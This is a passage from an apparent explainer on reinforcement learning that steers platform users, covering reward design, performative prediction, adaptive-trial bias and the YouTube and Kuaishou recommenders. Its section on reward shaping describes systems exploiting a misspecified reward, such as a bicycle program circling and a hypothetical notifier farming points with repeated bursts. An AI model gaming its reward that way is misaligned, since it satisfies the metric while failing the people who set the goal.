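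Suppose an engineer wants more frequent feedback and penalises the squared error in both periods. The total penalty is 5 for the two bursts and 25 for the habit, so the system goes back to bursts, even with a discount factor of 1, where later errors count in full. Lowering the discount factor doesn't change this choice, because the habit incurs its penalty of 25 in the first period. If only the final error counts, the system chooses the habit at any discount factor above 0, because discounting shrinks every plan's penalty by the same proportion. The choice therefore depends on the timing of the reward as well as the discount factor.

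Shmueli and Tafti leave open whether the gaps the system observes during the week also count as penalties. If these gaps only inform the system about Dan's current state, it can still plan a slow start. If every gap is also a penalty, the system will favour treatments that work quickly. The choice of reward terms therefore affects both how well the platform can steer behaviour and which behaviour it steers toward.

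Under the best plan, the last burst also takes 2 minutes away in the third period, so Dan drops back to 7 minutes if the platform does nothing more. The insurer has already taken its measurement by then, and a system whose reward stops at the deadline has no incentive to avoid the drop.

### The cost of waiting

A reward that comes only at the deadline reflects the goal accurately but gives the system little to learn from. A driver gets 35 notifications during the week, but there is only one final error, and it doesn't show which notifications helped.

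Delayed reward is also noisy. Suppose chance events push Dan's use up or down every day, independently and by similar amounts, and each push lasts until the end of the week. The variance on the seventh day is then seven times the variance after one day. The platform therefore needs about seven times as many drivers to estimate the effect of Monday's treatment on Sunday's outcome as precisely as its effect on Monday's. Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by replacing the rest of the week with an estimate, but any error in that estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier days.

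The usual way to avoid waiting for a delayed reward is to use a proxy, an early signal that helps predict the late outcome. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a user engages with a show in the 60 days after discovering it. This number isn't yet available for a newly released show, but it becomes easier to predict as the days go by, which the researchers call progressive feedback.

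They trained a statistical model on complete 60-day records of older shows, covering 8.77 million pairs of a user and a show. The model estimates a new show's eventual reward from the days observed so far, and how uncertain that estimate is. On shows that weren't in the training data, its predictions were fairly accurate after 10 days. The algorithm then picks each show with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, a method known as Thompson sampling.

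The paper also proves a limit on the expected regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best show. Leaving out a small rounding term, it has the form

$$\text{regret}\le e^{-I}\times(\text{limit with delayed rewards alone}),$$

where $I$ measures how much the early signals reveal about the long-term reward. If they reveal nothing, $I$ is 0 and the early signals don't help at all. If $I$ is 0.69, the limit halves. In the case where they reveal nothing, the algorithm can't do well until the first 60-day results arrive, however many users it serves each day. A platform with a billion users would still have to wait two months.

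In a Spotify A/B test on a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people, the version with progressive feedback did significantly better than the version without it, and the company now uses the idea in production. The mathematical model treats each recommendation as a separate event with a different user, so the algorithm doesn't plan sequences, but it still favours shows that people come back to for two months. A bandit can therefore learn to choose habit-forming treatments if its reward covers a long enough period, although it would not learn that a habit works best for Dan when a burst follows it.

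A proxy can mislead when the treatment changes what it predicts. Seven minutes of use usually predicts more later use than four minutes does. But Dan's seven minutes came from a burst and would soon fall to five, while his four minutes after a habit treatment would rise to six. A proxy model trained on logs without bursts would wrongly predict more later use after the burst.

*DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, includes a component that could in principle avoid the mistake. It predicts long-term reward from short-term signals, characteristics of the population and information about the intervention, so it can learn that the same early signal predicts different long-term rewards after different interventions, if the training data contain enough examples of each. The paper also reviews work on a simpler problem, in which a system records a sale that hasn't happened yet as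 a failure. Researchers correct for this by, for example, adjusting the labels or modelling the time since the click. None of those corrections would help with Dan, because his early figures are accurate but misleading.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way so that the system learns faster, but it can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

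A platform could make the same mistake with Dan over a longer period. Suppose the system gets a point each time his use moves a minute closer to the forecast of 9, and loses nothing when it moves away. It can send a burst that raises his use by 3 minutes, wait while it falls back by 2, and send another. Each round earns 3 points but brings Dan only 1 minute closer to the forecast.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

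$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

A move to a state with a higher potential then brings a bonus, and a move back brings a penalty of about the same size. Over a whole sequence, every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential at the end is zero, only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every plan. The bonuses therefore can't change which plan is best. Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the problem. Another bonus may still be harmless in a particular case.

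For Dan, let the potential be minus the squared gap, and zero once the deadline has passed. It starts at −25. With a discount factor of 0.9, two bursts earn a bonus of $0.9\times(-4)+25=21.4$ in the first period and 4 in the second, which is discounted to 3.6. The habit followed by a burst earns $0.9\times(-25)+25=2.5$ and then 25, which is discounted to 22.5. Both plans earn a total bonus of 25 after discounting, so their ranking depends only on the final error, and the plan that starts with the habit ranks higher.

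The formula has to be exact. Suppose the engineer leaves out the discount factor and rewards the plain reduction in squared error, on top of the penalty for the final error. The bonuses are then 21 and 3 for the two bursts, and 0 and 25 for the habit plan. After discounting and subtracting the final penalty, the bursts total 22.8 and the habit plan 22.5, so the bursts, the worse plan, again score higher.

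With a deadline, the engineer may want the potential to depend on the day as well as on the gap. The original theorem covered only fixed potentials. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

The guarantee concerns the policy the system would reach with enough experience, and a showcase week may end long before then. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning system with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its estimates. The potential works as a first guess about how good each state is, and Wiewiora warns that a bad guess can slow learning. Klassen suggests using a potential close to the true value function, which for the platform would mean a good forecast of each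 driver's final error.

The squared gap is a poor guess for Dan. It makes the state after a burst look much better than the state after a habit treatment, so the system will favour bursts at first. With enough drivers and time, it would correct this and learn to start with the habit treatment. If the insurer measures before then, many of the showcase drivers will have spent the week getting bursts.

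## How does this differ from supervised learning and from A/B testing?

In the driver example, the platform first uses supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded inputs and outcomes, to produce the forecasts. It then uses reinforcement learning to move the drivers towards those forecasts. Platforms also run A/B tests, which assign users at random to fixed versions of a product and compare the average results.

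### Supervised learning leaves the outcomes alone

Suppose the platform has last month's records for $n$ drivers. Driver $i$ has a profile $x_i$ and a measured rate of app use $y_i$. To train a model $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the platform looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Changing $\theta$ changes the predictions but not what drivers did last month. If Ana used the app for 6 minutes and the model predicts 12, the squared error is 36, and it shrinks only if the prediction moves closer to 6.

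Better models and more data can't remove all prediction error. Suppose Ana's app use varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, for reasons that can't be inferred from her profile. The expected squared error in predicting her use then can't fall below 4. A system that also sends her notifications can get below 4 by making her use vary less.

Supervised learning also relies on conditions staying the same between training and use, an assumption Shmueli and Tafti call continuity. Engineers usually hold back a random part of the records and measure the model's error on it. That error is a good guide to later performance only if new drivers behave like the recorded ones. Predictions usually get worse when conditions change, which is called dataset shift. Steering is an unusual dataset shift because it brings behaviour closer to the predictions, so the model can look better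 in use than in testing.

### When forecasts change what they forecast

The outcomes are fixed only during training. Once a company acts on its forecasts, the next batch of records depends partly on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this situation mathematically. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

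They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after a company deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss $\ell$ on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr].$$

The parameters now appear twice, once in the loss, as in ordinary training, and once in the data.

The following example is adapted from a coin-flip example in their paper. An app forecasts whether each user will open it tomorrow. Half the users are regulars, who have a 70 percent chance of opening it if left alone, and half are occasional users, who have a 30 percent chance. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, and forecasts $0.5+\theta$ for regulars and $0.5-\theta$ for occasional users. The app sends more prompts to users with high forecasts and fewer to users with low ones, so each percentage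 point that a forecast moves away from 50 shifts the user's actual chance of opening the app by a quarter of a point in the same direction.

Training on the old data gives $\theta=0.2$ and a forecast of 70 percent for regulars. Once the app acts on this forecast, 75 percent of regulars open the app. The engineers retrain the model, it forecasts 75 percent, and 76.25 percent open the app. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the share of regulars who open the app both settle at 76.7 percent. This model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining would not change it.

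The stable model still doesn't have the smallest possible error. In this example the performative risk, measured in squared error, is $0.25-0.4\theta+0.5\theta^2$, which is lowest at the performatively optimal model, $\theta=0.4$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for regulars | Regulars who open the app | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
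| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast for regulars is ten points too high. The model still has the smallest error because a yes-or-no outcome is easier to predict when its probability is far from one half, and the exaggerated forecasts push people's probabilities further from one half. An engineer who noticed the gap would probably retrain the model, which would lead back to the stable model.

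Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, split the performative risk into two parts. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is its replacement, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

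The first part is the new model's error on people as they behave now, and supervised learning reduces only this part. The second is the change in error that comes from changing their behaviour. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the first part from 0.179 to 0.197, because the bolder forecasts fit current behaviour worse. The change in behaviour then lowers the error by 0.027, to a total of 0.170.

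"Optimal" here refers to the company's error, not to anyone's welfare. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American school districts that forecast which students will graduate and give extra help to those with poor forecasts. If the system works well, those poor forecasts turn out wrong. The app example fits this case if the quarter-point shift is reversed. The stable model then gives weaker students a 34 percent chance of graduating, and 34 percent graduate. The optimal model gives them 36.7 percent, so they get less help and only 33.3 percent graduate. Its forecasts match the actual graduation rate less closely, but its total error is slightly smaller.

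Optimal models are also harder to find than stable ones. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and behaviour responds only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can in general be far from optimal. A company can check that a model is stable using the data the model produces, but to check that it is optimal, Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the company would have to know how people would behave under every other model. Routine retraining therefore doesn't search for ways to steer behaviour, although a process that kept whichever models had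 the lowest error in use might find some.

The gain also depends on how much influence the company has. *Performative Power (2022)* defines performative power as a company's ability to steer the people who use its service, and shows that a company with little of it can't do better than ordinary supervised learning. If each point of forecast shifted behaviour by 0.01 points instead of 0.25, the optimal forecast for regulars would be 70.4 percent, and the company would gain almost nothing by exaggerating. Competition and outside options reduce this power.

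Predict-then-modify separates the forecast from the treatment, which the basic performative setting combines. In the app example, the forecast also determines the treatment, so the model has to be wrong about regulars to push them. The ride-sharing platform freezes Ana's forecast and chooses her notifications separately, so it can try to make the forecast exactly right. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic setting also has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. A system in that setting could not learn to start Dan with a habit and finish with a burst, though researchers have studied extensions in which earlier models still affect how people respond.

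*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that change the behaviour of a sample, of the whole population or of both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. This could happen if the platform steered the showcase drivers towards their scores and the insurer then used the scores it bought to warn high-risk drivers, who drove more carefully as a result. The insurer would then be relying on a model that looked excellent on the sample but failed on everyone else.

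### Comparing a few versions or billions of sequences

In an A/B test, an experimenter writes the versions, such as two notification schedules, and randomly assigns each user one. The odds of getting each version usually stay the same, and the experimenter decides beforehand when the test will end. The result is an average effect, such as 2 percent more visits with the new schedule. Reinforcement learning software chooses among options that engineers supply, changes the odds as users respond, and can run for as long as the product exists. It produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an option in each situation, instead of an average effect.

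A/B tests become impractical when there are too many possible treatments. With five options a day for 14 days, there are $5^{14}$, or about 6.1 billion, possible sequences. Detecting a difference between open rates of 30 and 31 percent takes roughly 33,000 users per version by the usual statistical standards, so testing every sequence would take about 200 trillion users. Shmueli and Tafti cite the huge number of possible interventions as a reason reinforcement learning suits platforms better than experiments designed by people.

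Reinforcement learning estimates a value for each option in each state instead of trying every sequence. With 200 states and five options, that makes 1,000 values. This shortcut depends on the Markov assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

An experimenter can reduce the testing just as much with a different assumption. If the effects of each day's treatment add up, there are only 56 effects to estimate, four differences among the five options for each of 14 days. A factorial experiment, which randomises each day's treatment separately, can estimate all of them together. This would work for Dan, because the effects on his final app use do add up. In the first period a burst adds 1 minute and a habit adds 2, while in the second a burst adds 3 and a habit adds nothing. An experimenter can use these four numbers to work out the result of every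 plan and find the best one. The method would fail if, say, a second burst in a row made Dan switch off his notifications.

When effects carry over from one period to the next, the result of an A/B test also depends on how long the test runs. Suppose a test gives some drivers like Dan a single burst and others a single habit treatment. The burst does better if the test ends after one period, but the habit treatment does better if it ends after two. The test can't show whether combining the treatments would work better still unless the experimenter includes the combination as a version.

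Averages hide timing in another way. *Time-sensitive RCTs in behavioral public policy (2026)* describes a hypothetical trial in which daily prompts help smokers quit, but only for the first two weeks. An average taken in week four combines people who quit early and stayed abstinent with people who relapsed in week three. Only the second group needed another prompt, and the average doesn't show when they needed it. Averages can also hide opposite effects. If a system raises Ana's app use by 3 minutes and lowers Ben's by 3, the average doesn't change, so a customer's A/B test might miss the steering.

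A platform can use A/B testing and reinforcement learning together, by making a learned policy one of the versions in an A/B test. Facebook and ByteDance tested their notification systems this way. Such a test shows whether the new policy did better on average than the old one, but not which treatments were responsible.

### What goes wrong with simple averages

Engineers also want to learn from the data that a reinforcement learning system collects. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a system learns while it is running, people analyse its records, and an improved version replaces it. The analysis matters because a system that acts on people can't practise as freely as a program learning to race cars in a simulator. People stop responding or delete the app after too many bad experiences.

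The records are hard to analyse because earlier responses affected which treatments people received later. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three draws. Say an app has two wordings for a notification, and users open each half the time. The app sends each wording once, then sends a third notification with whichever wording did better, or with the first wording if they tied.

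The app will record an average open rate of 43.75 percent for each wording, although the true rate is 50 percent, because it stops collecting data on a wording that starts badly. If the user ignores the first wording and opens the second, the app never sends the first again, and its recorded rate stays at zero. If the user opens the first and ignores the second, the app sends the first again, and the new result lowers its recorded rate from 100 percent to an average of 75 percent.

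Nie and colleagues proved that, in expectation, the measured averages don't exceed the true ones if two conditions hold. Improving a treatment's record must not make the system less likely to choose it, and when the system doesn't choose a treatment, that treatment's results must not affect its choice among the others. Many standard bandit methods, including epsilon-greedy, satisfy both conditions. But the proof assumes that the analyst fixes the treatment and the number of rounds in advance, and in practice engineers often stop when the results look good and report on the winning treatment.

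Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that both of these habits push the averages up. Suppose an engineer sends a new notification to one user after another, stops at the first open and reports the open rate. If the true rate is 30 percent, the average reported rate is 52 percent. Picking the best of several noisy results has a similar effect, so the winning notification may do worse than expected when the platform sends it to everyone. Shin and his co-authors called the earlier paper's message misleading for practitioners, because the upward and downward biases can combine to give an error in either direction.

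Pooling data from many users also makes their records dependent on one another. If Ana opens an evening message, the pooled policy becomes more likely to send one to Ben. In *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) showed that standard formulas can then understate the uncertainty of an estimate, and they derived a corrected formula. An engineer who used the standard formula could mistake a chance result for a real effect.

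The importance weights used for learning from logs can remove the bias from an average if the platform recorded the probability of every treatment and none was zero. The three-draw rule doesn't meet the second condition, because after the first two draws it gives one wording no chance of being chosen. Even researchers who work on adaptive trials often don't check for bias. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research. Where each check was relevant, 26 of 32 studies measured statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured bias, and 5 of 12 checked whether their confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

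Biased averages are less of a problem for a platform that only wants to steer people than for a researcher who wants to learn from the logs what each treatment did to them. The platform can choose well as long as it ranks the treatments correctly, and Deliu and colleagues note that good decisions don't require accurate estimates of effects.

### Trials that randomise the same person more than once

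Medical researchers have designed trials that study sequences of treatments while the experimenter controls the odds of being assigned each one. In a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART), participants go through a few stages, and the treatment options at a later stage can depend on how they responded to an earlier one.

Deliu and colleagues took their weight-loss example from a SMART. The trial first randomises people to the app alone or the app with coaching, then checks their weight after two, four and eight weeks. Anyone who falls short of the target is randomised again, to either a small addition (text messages) or a larger one (such as text messages plus coaching).

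This design compares four complete plans at once, because there are two ways to start and two ways to respond to a poor result. A person who does well on the app alone provides data for both plans that start with it. If both random draws are even, a person who does well has a one-half chance of following a given plan, while a person who needs more help has a one-quarter chance. The analysis therefore has to give the second person's result twice the weight, or the plan will look better than it is.

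A SMART usually has two to four stages, far too few for notifications. A micro-randomised trial makes a new random draw every time the app could act, which can mean hundreds or thousands of draws per person. DIAMANTE, for example, sends text messages that encourage people to walk more. Each day it randomly picks one of four time slots, one of four options for a motivational message and one of five options for feedback, which makes 80 possible combinations. The options for each kind of text include sending no message.

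The trial can test so many combinations because it is a factorial experiment repeated every day. Each day's result counts towards all three estimates, for the time slot, the message and the feedback. With 100 people and 14 days there would be 1,400 results, or about 350 for each time slot. As long as the odds stay fixed, past responses don't affect the draws, so the bias that Nie and colleagues found doesn't arise.

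DIAMANTE also combines this design with the other two methods. After two weeks of random draws, one group continues with them, while reinforcement learning makes the choices for a second group. A control group gets no messages. Researchers can compare the first two groups, as in an A/B test, to see whether learning does better than random selection, and use the randomised group to study individual messages.

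The trial measures how much a person's step count changes from one day to the next. Deliu and colleagues explain that trials of this kind typically rely on such short-term results and assume, on theoretical grounds, that they lead to better health later. Such a trial would miss the advantage of Dan's habit treatment unless its designers looked for delayed effects over a suitable period chosen in advance.

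### Uplift modelling estimates who will respond

Uplift modelling applies supervised learning to the results of treatments. An ordinary sales model predicts how much a customer will spend. An uplift model predicts how much a treatment will change that amount:

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\text{ treated}]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\text{ untreated}].$$

Here $Y$ is the customer's spending and $x$ is the profile. Nobody can observe both amounts for the same person at the same time, so the marketer estimates them from similar people, ideally in an experiment that randomised the treatment.

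Suppose Ana would spend 80 dollars without a coupon and 82 with one, while Ben would spend 20 without it and 45 with it. A marketer who looks only at predicted spending may send the coupon to Ana. A marketer using an uplift model would send it to Ben, because the coupon raises his spending by 25 dollars and hers by 2.

A predict-then-modify platform can use the same estimates for a different purpose. It withholds the coupon if it has told a customer that Ben will spend 20 dollars, and sends it if it has said 45. Its goal is to bring the sale close to the forecast, whatever the amount. An uplift model therefore gives a platform some of the knowledge it needs to steer people, but no reason to steer them toward a forecast.

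### The three approaches side by side

| | Supervised learning | A/B testing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the treatments | Nobody, since it only predicts | An experimenter writes them and chance assigns them | A policy picks them from a menu |
| Odds of each treatment | Not applicable | Usually fixed | Change with the user's state and with experience |
| Number of treatments | None | Usually a few versions | Many, including long sequences |
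| Effects on later behaviour | Ignored | Counted only if they appear before the test ends | Counted in the value of each treatment, except by bandits |
| When it ends | When training is finished | At a planned date or sample size | When the platform switches it off |
| Result | A model that predicts outcomes | An average effect | A policy |

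## Who writes the objective function, and what goes into it?

Whoever defines a system's reward has a large say in what happens to its users. The objective function is the total reward the system is built to maximise. Engineers choose which outcomes to measure, how much each one counts, how far ahead to look and how heavily to discount later rewards. They also decide which treatments the system may use, what it records about each user and when it stops counting rewards. Changing any of these last three can change how the system treats a user, even if the reward formula stays the same.

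### More than a reward formula

Engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou have published recommenders that differ on almost all of these choices. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube's, and *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's. The table compares them with the fictitious driver case from Shmueli and Tafti.

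| Choice | YouTube | Kuaishou | Driver case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Activity on videos the user clicks | Time until the next visit, plus watch time and interactions | App use on the seventh day |
| Treatments | Which videos to nominate | Eight weights for ranking videos | Volume, type and delivery of notifications |
| State | Past videos and responses, page, device, time | Age, gender, location, past behaviour, available videos | Forecast, profile, current app use |
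| How far ahead | 4 to 10 hours | All later visits, each worth 5 percent less than the one before | Seven days |

Kuaishou's goal came from a business measure, the number of daily active users, which Cai and colleagues call the core value of a short-video app. They found it hard to trace a return visit to any single video, so they based the objective on the time between visits and had the system learn which choices shorten it. They set the discount factor at 0.95 because it worked better in their system than other values.

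People outside the machine learning team can also shape the objective. In one of Kuaishou's layouts, users choose from thumbnails, so a click shows interest. *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper on a Kuaishou dataset, explains that videos play automatically in the layout people use most, so there is no click to count and viewing time becomes an important signal. An app designer who changes the layout therefore changes what the engineers can reward. In the driver case, the insurer is the customer and helps write the objective, because it has to accept app use as a measure of risk and agree to the seven days.

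Engineers who publish papers on such systems rarely record who approved the goal, and research on the algorithms usually starts with the goal already set. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume a "pre-defined" reward function. Rawat observes that engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute and deploy a policy that achieves it.

The system adds up rewards over a stretch of time called an episode, and where the episode ends affects what counts as success. *RecoMind* (2025), a paper on recommendation within a session, defines a session as a series of interactions close together in time. If the episode ends with the session, a video that satisfies Ana so well that she closes the app for the night looks like a failure, even if it brings her back in the morning. Cai and colleagues avoid this by treating all her visits as one endless sequence. Wang and colleagues also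 assume an endless sequence, but they ignore leaving and returning, so their system can't distinguish a user who comes back in an hour from one who comes back in a month.

### Three videos and five rewards

Suppose an app shows each of three videos to 100 people and gets these results.

| | Quiz | Argument | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who click | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Total minutes watched | 30 | 160 | 120 |
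| People who return the next day | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Average survey score out of 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The simplest reward, $r=1$ for a click and $r=0$ otherwise, favours the quiz. Zhang and colleagues note that companies commonly train models to predict the chance of a brief engagement such as a click, then show the item with the highest chance. *RecoMind* warns that such short-sighted recommenders can end up showing repetitive and narrow content.

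If the reward is watch time, the app shows the argument. To combine several outcomes $y_k$, engineers give each one a weight $w_k$ and add them up:

$$r=\sum_k w_k\,y_k.$$

If each minute has a weight of 1, the quiz scores higher than the argument only if a click is worth more than 13 minutes. Data can't settle what a click is worth, so someone has to decide. That decision can also be implicit in the choice of units. Part of Kuaishou's reward is watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts the same as one more second of watching.

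A platform can write a reward for return visits as $r=-T$, where $T$ is the time until the user comes back. Zhang and colleagues describe a related score for audio recommendations that combines the chance of a brief engagement with a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form. Cai and colleagues assume that retention, the share of users who come back, reflects satisfaction. That assumption is often reasonable, but people may also return to the argument to see who has replied to them. In the example, the argument brings back the most people and has the worst survey score.

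A platform can survey users about their satisfaction directly, but few people answer. It therefore fits a model to the answers it has and uses the predicted score as the reward, $r=\hat u(s,a)$, for everyone else. The answers may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it. If 4 percent of those who liked it answer the survey and 1 percent of the others do, 80 percent of the answers will be positive. The platform can correct for this if response rates depend on something it records, such as age, but not if they depend on satisfaction alone. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) is an attempt to use questionnaire answers in training, and it cites work on correcting for response rates.

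Engineers can also combine a main goal with a limit on harm. Let $m(a)$ be the minutes watched and $u(a)$ the survey score for video $a$. A constraint and a penalty look like this:

$$\max_a\, m(a)\ \text{ subject to }\ u(a)\ge 3,\qquad\quad \max_a\,\bigl[m(a)-\lambda\,(5-u(a))\bigr].$$

The constraint rules out the argument, so the app shows the documentary. The penalty leads to the same choice if $\lambda$ is 20, but not if it is 10. If a new version of the argument held people for 320 minutes, the app would show it even with a penalty of 20 per point, but the constraint would still rule it out. Facebook and LinkedIn use penalties to limit notifications, so a notification that brings enough activity is still worth sending.

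### YouTube's recommender

The YouTube system dates from 2018, so it is history by the standards of the field, but Chen and colleagues tested it unusually openly. It uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each recommendation directly instead of estimating the value of every option first. Each logged recommendation $a_t$ changes the policy in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\;R_t\;\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

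The last factor is the change that makes the video more likely in that state. $R_t$ is the reward that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. The fraction is an importance weight, in which $\beta$ stands for the earlier recommenders. If Ana watches a two-minute video and then an hour of others, the short video gets some credit for the whole hour. Chen and colleagues don't give the exact reward, but they say that it reflects different user activities and that a video gets nothing if the user doesn't click on it.

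The policy only nominates videos. It is one of many such programs at YouTube, and a separate ranking model decides what users see.

In live tests, Chen and colleagues measured three changes separately.

- Recommending some videos at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and training on the results raised viewing time by 0.07 percent.
- Adding the importance weights had no significant effect on viewing time, but people watched 0.53 percent more videos.
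- Adapting the method to pages with several recommendations raised viewing time by 0.85 percent, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16 percent.

The last change multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of recommendations and $\pi$ is the video's probability. With $K$ at 16, a video with a probability of 0.001 gets an update almost 16 times the usual size. A video with a probability of 0.3 is almost certain to appear on the page anyway, and its update falls to less than a tenth of the usual size, which leaves room for other good videos.

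In every test, the old and new versions used the same reward. The gains therefore show that YouTube got better at maximising its reward, not that the reward was a good one. The gains can't be added together, because each test started from a different version of the system. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos watched as a sign that people enjoyed themselves more. By that interpretation, the last change made people enjoy themselves slightly less, even though it brought the largest gain in viewing time.

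To limit noise, an earlier method used only the importance weight for the current recommendation and ignored those for later ones. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* builds on that method and adds multi-step corrections.

### Kuaishou's return visits

Kuaishou's retention system chooses videos indirectly, by weighting other models' predictions of how each user will respond to each video, such as whether she will watch for long, like it or comment. It sets a weight from 0 to 4 for each of eight predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. If one video scores 0.6 for a long view and 0.02 for a comment, and another scores 0.4 and 0.1, the first ranks higher when both weights are 1, by 0.62 to 0.50. Raising the weight for comments to 4 puts the second ahead, by 0.80 to 0.68. Product teams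 can set such weights by hand, but Kuaishou's system resets them for every request, so it determines how much a comment matters in pursuit of the goal that people gave it.

That goal is to minimise the total time between visits,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the gap after visit $i$. The discount of 5 percent applies only between visits. If it applied to every request, a visit with 20 requests would shrink the weight of everything after it by 64 percent, and the system would hardly care whether Ana came back next week.

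Return times are noisy, and they vary greatly between people. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual gap by a predicted one:

$$\text{cost}=\min\!\left(\frac{T}{\hat T},\,3\right),\qquad \hat T=(1-p)\,T_{60}.$$

Here $T_{60}$ is the time within which 60 percent of returns happen, and $p$ is the predicted chance that this user will return within that time. If $T_{60}$ is 20 hours and $p$ is 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben, her predicted gap is 5 hours and his is 15. If both come back after 10 hours, Ana's cost is 2 and Ben's is 0.67, so the same gap counts as a bad result for her and a good one for him.

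Because returns are rare compared with requests, the system also gets rewards for watch time, for interactions and for reaching unfamiliar states. These extra rewards don't have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best policy unchanged, so they may change it. Cai and colleagues give the two parts of the objective equal weight, although the penalty for a late return never exceeds 3 per visit and watch time can run to hundreds of seconds. Unless the engineers rescaled watch time, which they don't mention, the objective may have depended more on watch time than on returns.

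Kuaishou tested the system on randomly assigned users against a standard method of searching for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45 percent more often. Daily active users were 0.2 percent higher, one-day retention was 0.053 percent higher, and seven-day retention was 0.063 percent higher. Much of the gain appeared between days 80 and 100, so a two-week test would have missed it.

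The live test changed the algorithm and the objective together, so it doesn't show how much the objective contributed. A simulation based on Kuaishou's records is more informative. Cai and colleagues trained a basic version of the system twice, once counting only the next return and once counting later ones too. Counting later returns reduced the average gap between visits from 2.001 to 1.961 days, and adding their other techniques reduced it to 1.892.

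Kuaishou's engineers have since tried other objectives. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewards the growth of a relationship between a viewer and a creator. The system gets a separate reward of 1 whenever the viewer clicks, watches for long enough, follows the creator or sends a gift. Clicks occur in about 3 percent of cases and gifts in only 0.01 percent, so the model uses the more common events to help it learn about the rare ones. A step ends when the same viewer next interacts with the same creator, which may take a long time. Because Kuaishou's logs cover too short a period, Li and colleagues could match only 47 percent of these pairs of events, and they trained another model to estimate the missing states. Storage limits therefore also affected what the system learned to value. They report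 higher user satisfaction and profits in A/B tests.

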